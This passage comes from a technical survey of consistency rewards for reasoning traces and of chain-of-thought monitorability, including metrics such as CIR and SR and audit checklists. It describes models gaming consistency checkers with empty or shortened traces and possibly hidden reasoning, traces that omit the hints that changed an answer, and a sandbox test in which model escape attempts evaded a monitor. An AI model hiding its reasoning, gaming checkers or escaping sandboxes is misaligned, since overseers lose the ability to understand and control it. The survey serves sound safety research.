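Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each reward within the group. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *CORA* sets $\alpha$ to 1, and sets $\beta$ to 0.5 for mathematics and puzzles and 0.05 for spatial questions. The smaller weight on consistency limits its influence, but consistent wrong answers can still benefit. If all eight answers are wrong and four are consistent, those four each get +0.5 when $\beta$ is 0.5.

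Separate normalisation also magnifies small differences, because it divides by the standard deviation. Eight scores between 0.97 and 0.99 can affect the update as much as eight scores spread between 0 and 1. On spatial questions, the paper's training schedule turns on the consistency score after 200 steps, halves its weight every 40 steps, and turns it off when the weight falls below 0.05. By the published formula, the division should cancel this gradual reduction, so the score would keep nearly its full effect for about 100 steps and then stop.

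**Rewarding a second answer.** Huang and colleagues turn their option-shuffling test into a reward by adding a bonus that depends on the answers before and after shuffling. The totals below exclude rewards for format and length.

| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
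| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

A right answer that the trace doesn't support loses only 0.1 points out of 2, so the scheme only weakly penalizes the contradictions that outcome labels reward. It does more for sound traces followed by a wrong answer, which receive 0.9 points. The 0.3 points for repeating a wrong answer have the same weakness as a simple bonus, although accuracy on the video benchmark MMVU fell from 65.6% to 64.3% when the team removed them.

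**Ranking the correct responses.** Jia and colleagues have a language model rank all the correct responses to a question by the quality of their reasoning, allowing ties. Let $K$ be the number of correct responses, $b_i$ the number ranked below response $i$, and $c_i$ the number tied with it. The method, called Groupwise Ranking Reward, gives each correct response

$$R_i = 1 + s_i - \bar s, \qquad s_i = \frac{b_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c_i}{K-1}$$

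where $\bar s$ is the mean of the scores. Wrong responses get 0, and a lone correct response gets 1. In the paper's example, the judge ranks A first, B and C equal, and D last. The final column shows the advantages if the group also contains four wrong responses.

| Response | Score $s_i$ | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | +1.79 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | +0.89 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | +0.89 |
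| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each wrong response | None | 0 | −0.89 |

If D is the contradiction, its advantage falls from +1 under an answer-only reward to 0. In a group of eight with more than four correct responses, ranking D alone in last place would make its advantage negative. A self-contradicting response that is the only correct one still gets the full +2.65, because the judge has nothing to compare it with. The method therefore does not address cases where a single response reaches the right answer by luck on the hardest questions.

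The next table applies the designs to the earlier group of eight, treating consistency as a yes-or-no score. The last row shows a stricter rule that rewards an answer only if it is both right and consistent.

| Reward | Right, consistent | Right, inconsistent | Wrong, consistent | Wrong, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Added bonus of 1 | +1.88 | +0.21 | +0.21 | −1.46 |
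| Added bonus of 0.5 | +2.02 | +0.94 | −0.13 | −1.21 |
| Product | +2.14 | +1.24 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Separate normalisation, $\beta$ = 0.5 | +2.12 | +1.09 | −0.19 | −1.22 |
| Groupwise ranking | +2.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Right and consistent only | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

Only the strict rule penalises the contradiction in this group, but it also treats every falsely flagged response as a wrong answer.

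All the consistency rewards can still separate good traces from bad ones when every answer in a group is right. But these groups also expose the model to the checker's mistakes. If seven of eight correct responses pass and the checker wrongly flags the eighth, a simple bonus gives that sound response an advantage of −2.65. A checker that wrongly flags 3% of consistent responses would make at least one such mistake in 22% of groups of eight. The figure would be 70% at the 14% error rate of *CORA*'s classifier on mathematics.

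### What the rewards achieved

The best-controlled comparison comes from Jia and colleagues, who trained the same starting model on the same data with four different rewards.

| Reward | Correct | Correct but inconsistent | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Answer only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| Plus a process reward model | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
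| Plus a judge scoring each response | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| Plus groupwise ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

Contradictions fell from 6.2% of responses to 1.5% with separate scoring and 1.2% with ranking. The two methods differ by only about eight responses in 2,500, so ranking's clearer advantage was its higher accuracy. Ranking also needs one call to the judge per question instead of eight. Some of the fall from 6.2% could be chance, because the team's other answer-only run on the same data ended at 3.0%.

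The open-ended questions give cleaner evidence that ranking improved consistency, because accuracy was 44.7% with or without ranking, while the rate of correct but inconsistent answers fell from 3.1% to 0.4%. However, the judge assessed the reasoning as a whole, so these results don't show what rewarding consistency alone would achieve.

The process reward model kept contradictions low but eliminated almost all the gain in accuracy. Jia and colleagues suggest that the model's traces drifted away from the kind of text the process reward model had been trained on. Its inputs may also have been a problem, because it scored the steps of the trace without the final answer and so could not compare the two. It then averaged the scores, so one bad step out of ten would lower the average by only 0.1.

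*CORA* reports lower inconsistency than standard GRPO in 17 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and higher accuracy in 15. Inconsistency was higher in the other three, all of which involved models with 2 or 3 billion parameters. On PuzzleVQA, the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses that were both correct and consistent rose from 62.6% to 73.6%, while overall accuracy rose by only about half a percentage point. The model mostly learned to write traces that matched answers it could already give. This doesn't show that it used those traces to reach the answers.

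Accuracy among that model's consistent responses fell on three of the five benchmarks, from 80.5% to 80.0% on CVBench, from 27.2% to 26.4% on MathVision and from 74.8% to 73.2% on MathVista. These drops may have occurred because the newly consistent responses were to harder questions, but they are still a reason not to treat better agreement as evidence of better reasoning.

The shuffling reward raised accuracy by 0.3 to 4.8 points over standard GRPO on five benchmarks. The largest gain was on MMVU, which Huang and colleagues also used to compare bonus sizes, so this gain is probably somewhat too high. Zhang and colleagues report that their judge was hard to evaluate reliably without the consistency reward, but they give no contradiction rate with or without it.

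Some evidence beyond the original exam supports the consistency penalty in Lin and colleagues' law experiment. On questions with recombined options, the penalty raised the share of responses that were both correct and consistent from 14.6% to 23.7%, without any training on that format. Qualified experts also rated 50 responses in each subject on a five-point scale. The full method raised the correctness score from 3.0 to 3.1 in law and from 3.5 to 3.8 in medicine. These gains are modest, and each training step took about 3.5 minutes instead of 2.

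### How a model can game the checker

The easiest way to avoid a contradiction is to write very little. For example, a trace that consists only of "The answer is 10", followed by the answer 10, is consistent but contains no reasoning.

When Lin and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter checker, their model moved towards simple, superficial traces, because the weak checker could follow these more easily and training favoured them. A checker made of text-matching rules did worse. The model wrote short responses tailored to its patterns, and accuracy was 11.4% lower.

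Even with a 7-billion-parameter checker, traces became much shorter when the team skipped the first stage, 15 steps that reward option-by-option discussion whether or not the answer is right. More traces also gave one general argument without discussing individual options, even on questions that needed detailed analysis. The penalty also applies when the checker can't find a clear conclusion, so a long, complicated argument is more likely to be penalized than a short assertion. The team suspects that the model may even have learned to hide complex reasoning.

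Shorter traces aren't always a sign of gaming. With the full method, general arguments also became more common after the first stage, but then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge's responses were about 15% shorter after reinforcement learning, and they present this as greater efficiency. Someone has to read the traces to tell whether the missing text was useful.

A consistency reward can also dominate the updates late in training. When *CORA* added the rewards before normalising them, inconsistency on CVBench fell to 1.2%, compared with 7.4% under separate normalisation. But accuracy was 76.1%, lower than with separate normalisation (78.2%) or no consistency reward (77.8%). *CORA* attributes this to the answers in a group becoming increasingly alike late in training, so that differences in consistency determine most of the update.

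The 1.2% may also be too low. The paper excludes responses without a readable trace and answer from its inconsistency rate, and its figures imply that at least 79.5% of the remaining CVBench responses were correct. If overall accuracy counts unreadable responses as wrong, at least 4% of all CVBench responses must have been unreadable.

### Whether the evaluating judge was independent

A model that has learned to exploit one checker may look consistent to any judge with the same weaknesses, so a fair evaluation needs a judge that was not used to compute the reward.

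| Study | Source of the consistency signal | Evaluation of the traces | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V3, plus expert ratings of quality | Different models |
| Huang and colleagues | The trained model's second answer and the answer key | GPT-4o-mini, plus experts on 50 questions per benchmark | Different models and methods |
| *CORA* | Classifier trained on GPT-5's labels | GPT-5 | Not independent |
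| Jia and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Unnamed model | Unknown |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No published consistency rate | Not applicable |
| Lee and colleagues | The base model's verdicts on each option | GPT-4o, on 100 questions | Different models |

The problem is clearest in *CORA*. If GPT-5 tends to miss a certain kind of contradiction, the classifier can learn to reward that kind, and GPT-5 will miss it again in the evaluation.

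Huang and colleagues' check is the most independent, but their experts found an improvement over standard GRPO of only four responses on one benchmark and two on the other. Lin and colleagues used separate models, but they compared DeepSeek-V3 with a human reader only on responses from ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't show whether DeepSeek-V3 would detect the vague traces that a consistency reward can encourage.

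### When to stop training

A developer using a consistency reward should save a checkpoint just before turning the reward on, then test later checkpoints at regular intervals on the same set of about 500 questions. Three tests check for the failures described above.

1. **Run a held-out checker.** This should be a model from a different family that played no part in the reward or in labelling data for it. If the rewarding checker's inconsistency rate falls from 8% to 2% while the held-out checker's falls only from 8% to 7%, the model is probably learning to satisfy one checker. The developer should also use the held-out checker to track the share of all responses that are both correct and consistent, and stop when that share begins to fall. Responses with no readable answer or conclusion have to stay in the total.
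2. **Measure trace length.** The developer should compare the median length with that of the saved checkpoint, separately for easy and hard questions. No published threshold exists, but a drop of more than a fifth on hard questions is a reasonable trigger for pausing the run and reading the traces.
3. **Read a sample by hand.** A person reads 50 traces from the saved checkpoint and 50 from the current one, in random order and with the final answers hidden. For each trace, the reader writes down the conclusion and whether the trace gives a real reason for it. If clearly more of the current traces lack a reason, the developer should stop the run. Even if all 50 current traces pass, as many as 6% of the model's traces could still lack one.

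If a checkpoint fails, the developer can return to the last one that passed. The developer should then improve or replace the checker before resuming, because just lowering the bonus would still reward the same exploit.

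## What contradictions mean for monitoring a model's reasoning

Contradictions matter to people who read traces to find out what a model is doing or why, even when the answers are right. A monitor can be a person or another language model, and it might read a coding agent's trace for signs that the agent plans to cheat on its tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. It improves with better monitors and more informative traces. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) defines it more broadly, to cover anything an overseer can learn from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence.

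OpenAI measures monitorability in three ways. In an intervention test, researchers change something, for example by adding a hint to the question, and check whether the monitor can tell from the trace that the change affected the answer. In a process test, the monitor identifies which method the model used to solve a problem that has only a few possible solution methods. In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something measurable about the output, such as whether a program exploits a flaw in its tests. In almost every setting, monitors that read the traces did substantially better than those given only actions and final outputs.

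### Agreement, sufficiency and causation

A trace can have three properties that are easy to confuse:

- **Agreement:** the trace's conclusion matches the final answer.
- **Sufficiency:** a reader could work out the answer from the reasoning, without relying on the stated conclusion.
- **Causation:** the model gave its answer because of the trace, and would probably have answered differently without it.

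Suppose five people each buy a $4 ticket and the group pays one $3 booking fee. The model gives the correct total, $23. Each of the invented traces below has only one of the three properties.

| Trace | Answer without the trace | Agrees | Sufficient | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have checked the costs carefully and the total is $23." | $23 | Yes | No | No |
| "Five tickets at $4 each plus one $3 fee makes $25." | $23 | No | Yes | No |
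| "The booking fee is easy to forget." | $20 | No | No | Yes |

The second trace is a contradiction, but a reader can still do the sum and get 23. The model can use the third as a reminder of the fee, but a reader can't learn the total from it. The title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) makes the general point that a monitor may learn little from a trace even if the model needs it. Traces can also have two of the properties. STaR's developers produced some rationales by showing the model the answer, and these could agree with that answer and be sufficient without having caused it.

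The checks for contradictions in the earlier sections mostly measure agreement. A monitor asking why a model behaved as it did mainly needs causation.

### How to measure sufficiency and causal importance

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, developed a metric for each of the last two properties. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) cuts the trace off after each token and makes the model answer immediately. For a question $q$, a trace $t$ of $T$ tokens and the model's original answer $y$, let $p_k$ be the probability of $y$ given only the first $k$ tokens. Then

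$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if the answer is exactly as likely with the shortened trace as with the full one. Its maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms.

Suppose the probability of the final answer jumps from 10% to 90% at some point in the trace. The divergence is 0.53 before the jump and 0 after it, so CIR depends on when the jump happens.

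| When the answer becomes likely | CIR |
|---|---|
| Before the trace begins | 0 |
| After the first tenth | 0.05 |
| Halfway through | 0.27 |
| After nine tenths | 0.48 |

A CIR near zero may therefore mean that the model chose its answer before writing the trace, or that it solved the problem in the first few lines and spent the rest of the trace checking. In the second case, the trace did produce the answer.

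CIR can be high even when the trace makes the model's final answer less likely, because the divergence is the same in either direction. Suppose a model starts out 90% likely to answer 10, derives −11 halfway through its trace, and is then only 10% likely to answer 10 but does so anyway. Its CIR is 0.27.

To compute the other metric, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), a program first deletes any exact match of the final answer from the trace, leaving $t'$. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then uses the reasoning in $t'$ to produce an answer twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ.

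If the trace is complete, seeing the question should not change the reader's answer. But SR only compares the reader's answers with and without the question, and never compares them with the model's answer. If a trace derives −11 and the model then answers 10, the reader would answer −11 both times and the trace would receive a full score. An auditor who uses SR therefore also has to compare the reader's answer with the model's.

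### What outcome rewards did to both

Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded puzzles and problems, with 20,000 examples per task. They chose tasks on which the model sometimes succeeded before this training. The model had already learned to follow instructions but had not been trained to write long traces, and it could use at most 1,024 tokens for reasoning.

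CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved, and the correlation between starting and final scores was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. Three other models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters also ended with low scores on many tasks, although SR generally rose in the largest. In the most extreme example, Llama 3.2-3B's trace for the number puzzle futoshiki became the words "reasoning process here", copied from the template in its prompt.

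To test whether the traces had helped, the team then trained models to answer directly, without a trace. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason averaged about 5 points lower in accuracy than the direct-answer models, while on the other tasks they averaged 18 points higher. This is good evidence that the traces contributed little on the first group of tasks.

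CIR rose or stayed the same on 21 tasks, so these results don't show that outcome rewards usually make traces less important. Both CIR and SR rose reliably where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, where CIR went from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. A model plausibly comes to rely on its trace when it can't solve the problem otherwise.

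Supervised training on a few good traces helped considerably. For eight tasks with scores near zero, the team had o3-mini write solutions as if teaching a student, trained the model to reproduce the reasoning but not the final answers, and then applied GRPO.

| Expert traces per task | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0.05 | Under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
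| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of traces. Many developers already train on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, so the worst results may apply mainly to those who don't.

The team also added CIR or SR to the outcome reward, with the same weight as a correct answer. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same. A model could game SR by copying the question into its trace, so the team rescored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained. But the same small model computed SR for both the reward and the evaluation, and the team didn't test whether the new traces helped a monitor detect anything. The extra reward didn't reliably improve accuracy on tasks the model almost never solved.

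### Whether contradictions mislead a monitor

A monitor that predicts a model's behaviour from its trace will be wrong when the model doesn't do what the trace suggests. On the law exam used by Lin and colleagues, reinforcement learning lowered the share of traces that supported the final answer from 92% to 69%. Such a monitor could therefore predict at most 92% of the answers correctly before reinforcement learning and 69% afterwards, apart from lucky guesses on traces with no conclusion.

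Self-contradicting reasoning makes it hard for monitors to find out why a model gave its answer. This is a more serious problem than being unable to predict the answer, which monitors seldom need to do because they can read it. Suppose a model that screens loan applications concludes in its trace that an applicant's income is high enough, then rejects the application. The monitor can see that the trace doesn't explain the rejection, but can't see the actual reason.

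Scoring the same monitor separately on contradictory and consistent traces would test this claim directly, but no such comparison appears to have been published. In a related experiment, reported in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and Mackay (2026) had eight language models look for errors in 237 model-written solutions to difficult physics questions, with and without the correct answer. When the solution's final answer was wrong, the models caught 30 percentage points more of the faulty solutions if they had the correct answer. When the final answer was right but the reasoning contained an error, the share caught changed by −8 points (95% interval −20 to +3), so there was no sign of improvement.

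In a second experiment, the team told seven monitors that each solution's wrong conclusion was the correct answer. The monitors flagged these solutions 66 points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. They seem to have matched conclusions at the expense of checking the argument, a weakness that outcome labels share.

This doesn't show how well monitors handle contradictions, because most errors behind right answers need not involve one. A monitor might do better on a trace that derives −11 but answers 10, since the mismatch is easy to see. An auditor could test this with questions that contain a misleading hint. They would first determine which answers the hint changed, then compare how often the monitor identifies the hint's influence in contradictory and consistent traces.

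### Contradictions as a warning

The opposite view is that a contradiction helps a monitor, because it shows that the trace is incomplete. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) recommends flagging any divergence between a model's thinking section and its answer text. In 55.4% of the cases it studied where the thinking section acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint, the answer text did not mention that influence, so a monitor would detect it only by comparing the two.

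Contradictions can also help predict whether the answer is right, though how much they help varies a lot between tasks. Inconsistent responses were wrong more often than consistent ones on the law exam, but not on the visual puzzles in *CORA*.

For safety evaluations, where the output may be a decision or a long reply, *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) adds two warning signs besides an answer that reverses the reasoning's conclusion. The reasoning may raise specific considerations that the answer ignores, or it may be too thin to have plausibly produced the answer. Checking for these signs would catch responses that pass when only the conclusions are compared.

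Many unreliable traces contain no contradiction to warn a monitor. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and inserted hints, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its trace between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. In the remaining cases, the model could argue for the hinted option on other grounds and then choose it, producing a response that doesn't contradict itself but omits the hint that changed the answer.

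### Performative traces

A trace is performative if it continues to look like deliberation after the model has settled on its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks. After each step, they estimated the probability of the correct answer from the model's internal activations, and treated the model as committed if the estimate exceeded 30%. They then checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. On average, the model's internal commitment matched the text on only 61.9% of steps.

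Of about 168,000 mismatches, the team classed 58.0% as "confabulated steps", where the model keeps writing but the internal estimate barely changes. Replacing the text of steps that showed only this type of mismatch changed accuracy by just 0.2 points, which suggests that those steps had little effect on the answers. Another 15.5% were "contradictory states", which are strong disagreements between the internal estimate and whether the text has stated the answer. The name is confusing here because the trace's conclusion may still match the final answer.

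A mismatch in timing isn't always a fault. A model that writes 2x = 20 may have already computed x = 10 internally, and the next line would still describe the method accurately. The measurement also tracks only the correct answer, so it is less informative about traces that lead to wrong ones. The replacement experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the 61.9%. Together they make it likely that a good deal of reasoning text agrees with the answer without helping to produce it.

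Li and colleagues also compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. At 32 billion parameters, the retrained model had fewer confabulated steps but more contradictory states. A training method can therefore reduce one kind of mismatch while another becomes more common. However, this comparison can't separate the effects of the reinforcement learning, supervised training and distillation behind the retrained model.

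### Whether to train contradictions away

A model can satisfy a consistency reward by changing its answers to follow its traces, or by changing its traces to match answers it would have given anyway. The second approach removes the contradiction that would have warned a monitor, but the trace reveals no more about how the model reached its answer. In *CORA*'s puzzle results, consistency improved far more than accuracy, which looks more like the second approach. Models can also exploit flaws in the consistency checker. Any training that optimises traces may teach a model to write reasoning that conceals what it is doing.

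The case for training is that some rewards tie the trace to the output more closely than a comparison of conclusions does. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for making the model's own output more likely than other traces for the same prompt do. The model writes several traces for one prompt, each followed by an output. Let $p_i$ be the probability of output $i$ after its own trace, $\bar p_i$ its average probability over all the traces in the group, and $\ell_i$ its length in tokens. The reward is

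$$r_i = \frac{1}{\ell_i}\,\log\frac{p_i}{\bar p_i}$$ Take four rollouts that all answer 10, three of which derive 10 and one −11. If the answer is a single token with probability 95% after each sound trace and 20% after the faulty one, each sound trace gets +0.22 and the contradiction gets −1.34. No checker has to read the text.

The method would not penalise contradictions that arise because the model reliably computes the answer outside the trace. If the model always computes 10 internally, for example, the answer might have a probability of 95% after all four traces, and every reward would then be 0.

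Anwar and colleagues showed that their method can help monitoring. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to write shorter traces, which lowered a judge's rating of how complete and readable its reasoning was. The method then recovered 56% of that loss on a set of graduate-level science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24%. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter coding model whose traces rarely revealed that its programs would fail hidden tests. With their method, the share of these programs that a monitor caught from the trace rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer traces instead raised the share caught to only 3.9%.

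Bakker and Anwar (2026), in a summary with the same title, add that the training made traces more consistent with outputs in every setting they describe. So consistency and monitorability can improve together. But consistency rose because the traces became more informative, and a reward for matching conclusions may not make them more informative. A developer who wants to remove contradictions should also measure, before and after training, whether the trace affects the answer.

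### The state of monitoring in late 2026

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that monitorability had hardly changed during two of its largest reinforcement learning runs, apart from a rise in the early steps. It cautioned that much larger runs might have a different effect.

OpenAI was more pessimistic a year later. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) assesses monitorability indirectly, through how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better before any further training also solve problems better without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect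 but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which came from direct tests of monitors on particular runs.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of models before release. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), gives some of the figures. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were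 also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

A model that can solve a 40-minute problem internally can write a faulty derivation and still answer correctly. It can also write a flawless derivation that it didn't need, which a consistency check will pass. As models get better at solving problems without a written trace, agreement between trace and answer becomes weaker evidence that the trace produced the answer.

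Monitoring actions alone may not make up for this. AISI ran a test in simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to limit what a model can do, with a monitor that did not read traces. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused.

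### What a low contradiction rate supports

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 responses from the model a developer plans to release and finds only 10 contradictions and no unsupported answers. The auditor may conclude that, on questions like these, the trace's conclusion is a reliable guide to the final answer, but would need other evidence for any stronger claim.

| Claim | Evidence the auditor needs |
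|---|---|
| The trace's conclusion predicts the answer | A low rate of contradictions and unsupported answers |
| A reader could reach the answer from the reasoning | SR, plus a comparison with the model's own answer |
| The trace affected the answer | CIR, or the model's answer without the trace |
| The trace mentions what influenced the answer | Tests with inserted hints |
| The reasoning is sound | A competent grader or expert reader |

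*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) takes a similar approach to monitoring as a whole. It describes five conditions that must all hold and proposes a separate indicator for each, so a good result on one can't make up for a failure on another.

If the auditor can run only one more test, the most useful is probably to make the model answer without a trace. Suppose the model gives the same final answer as before to 850 of the 1,000 questions. For those questions, the auditor has no evidence that the model needed its trace, even though 99% of the traces agree with their answers. The model may still have used the trace when it had one, so the result raises doubt about the reasoning but doesn't prove it was performative.

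The auditor should also ask whether the developer rewarded consistency during training. If contradictions fell from 6% to 1% but CIR stayed near zero, the model has probably learned to write traces that match its answers, and monitoring those traces reveals little more than before about how it reaches them.
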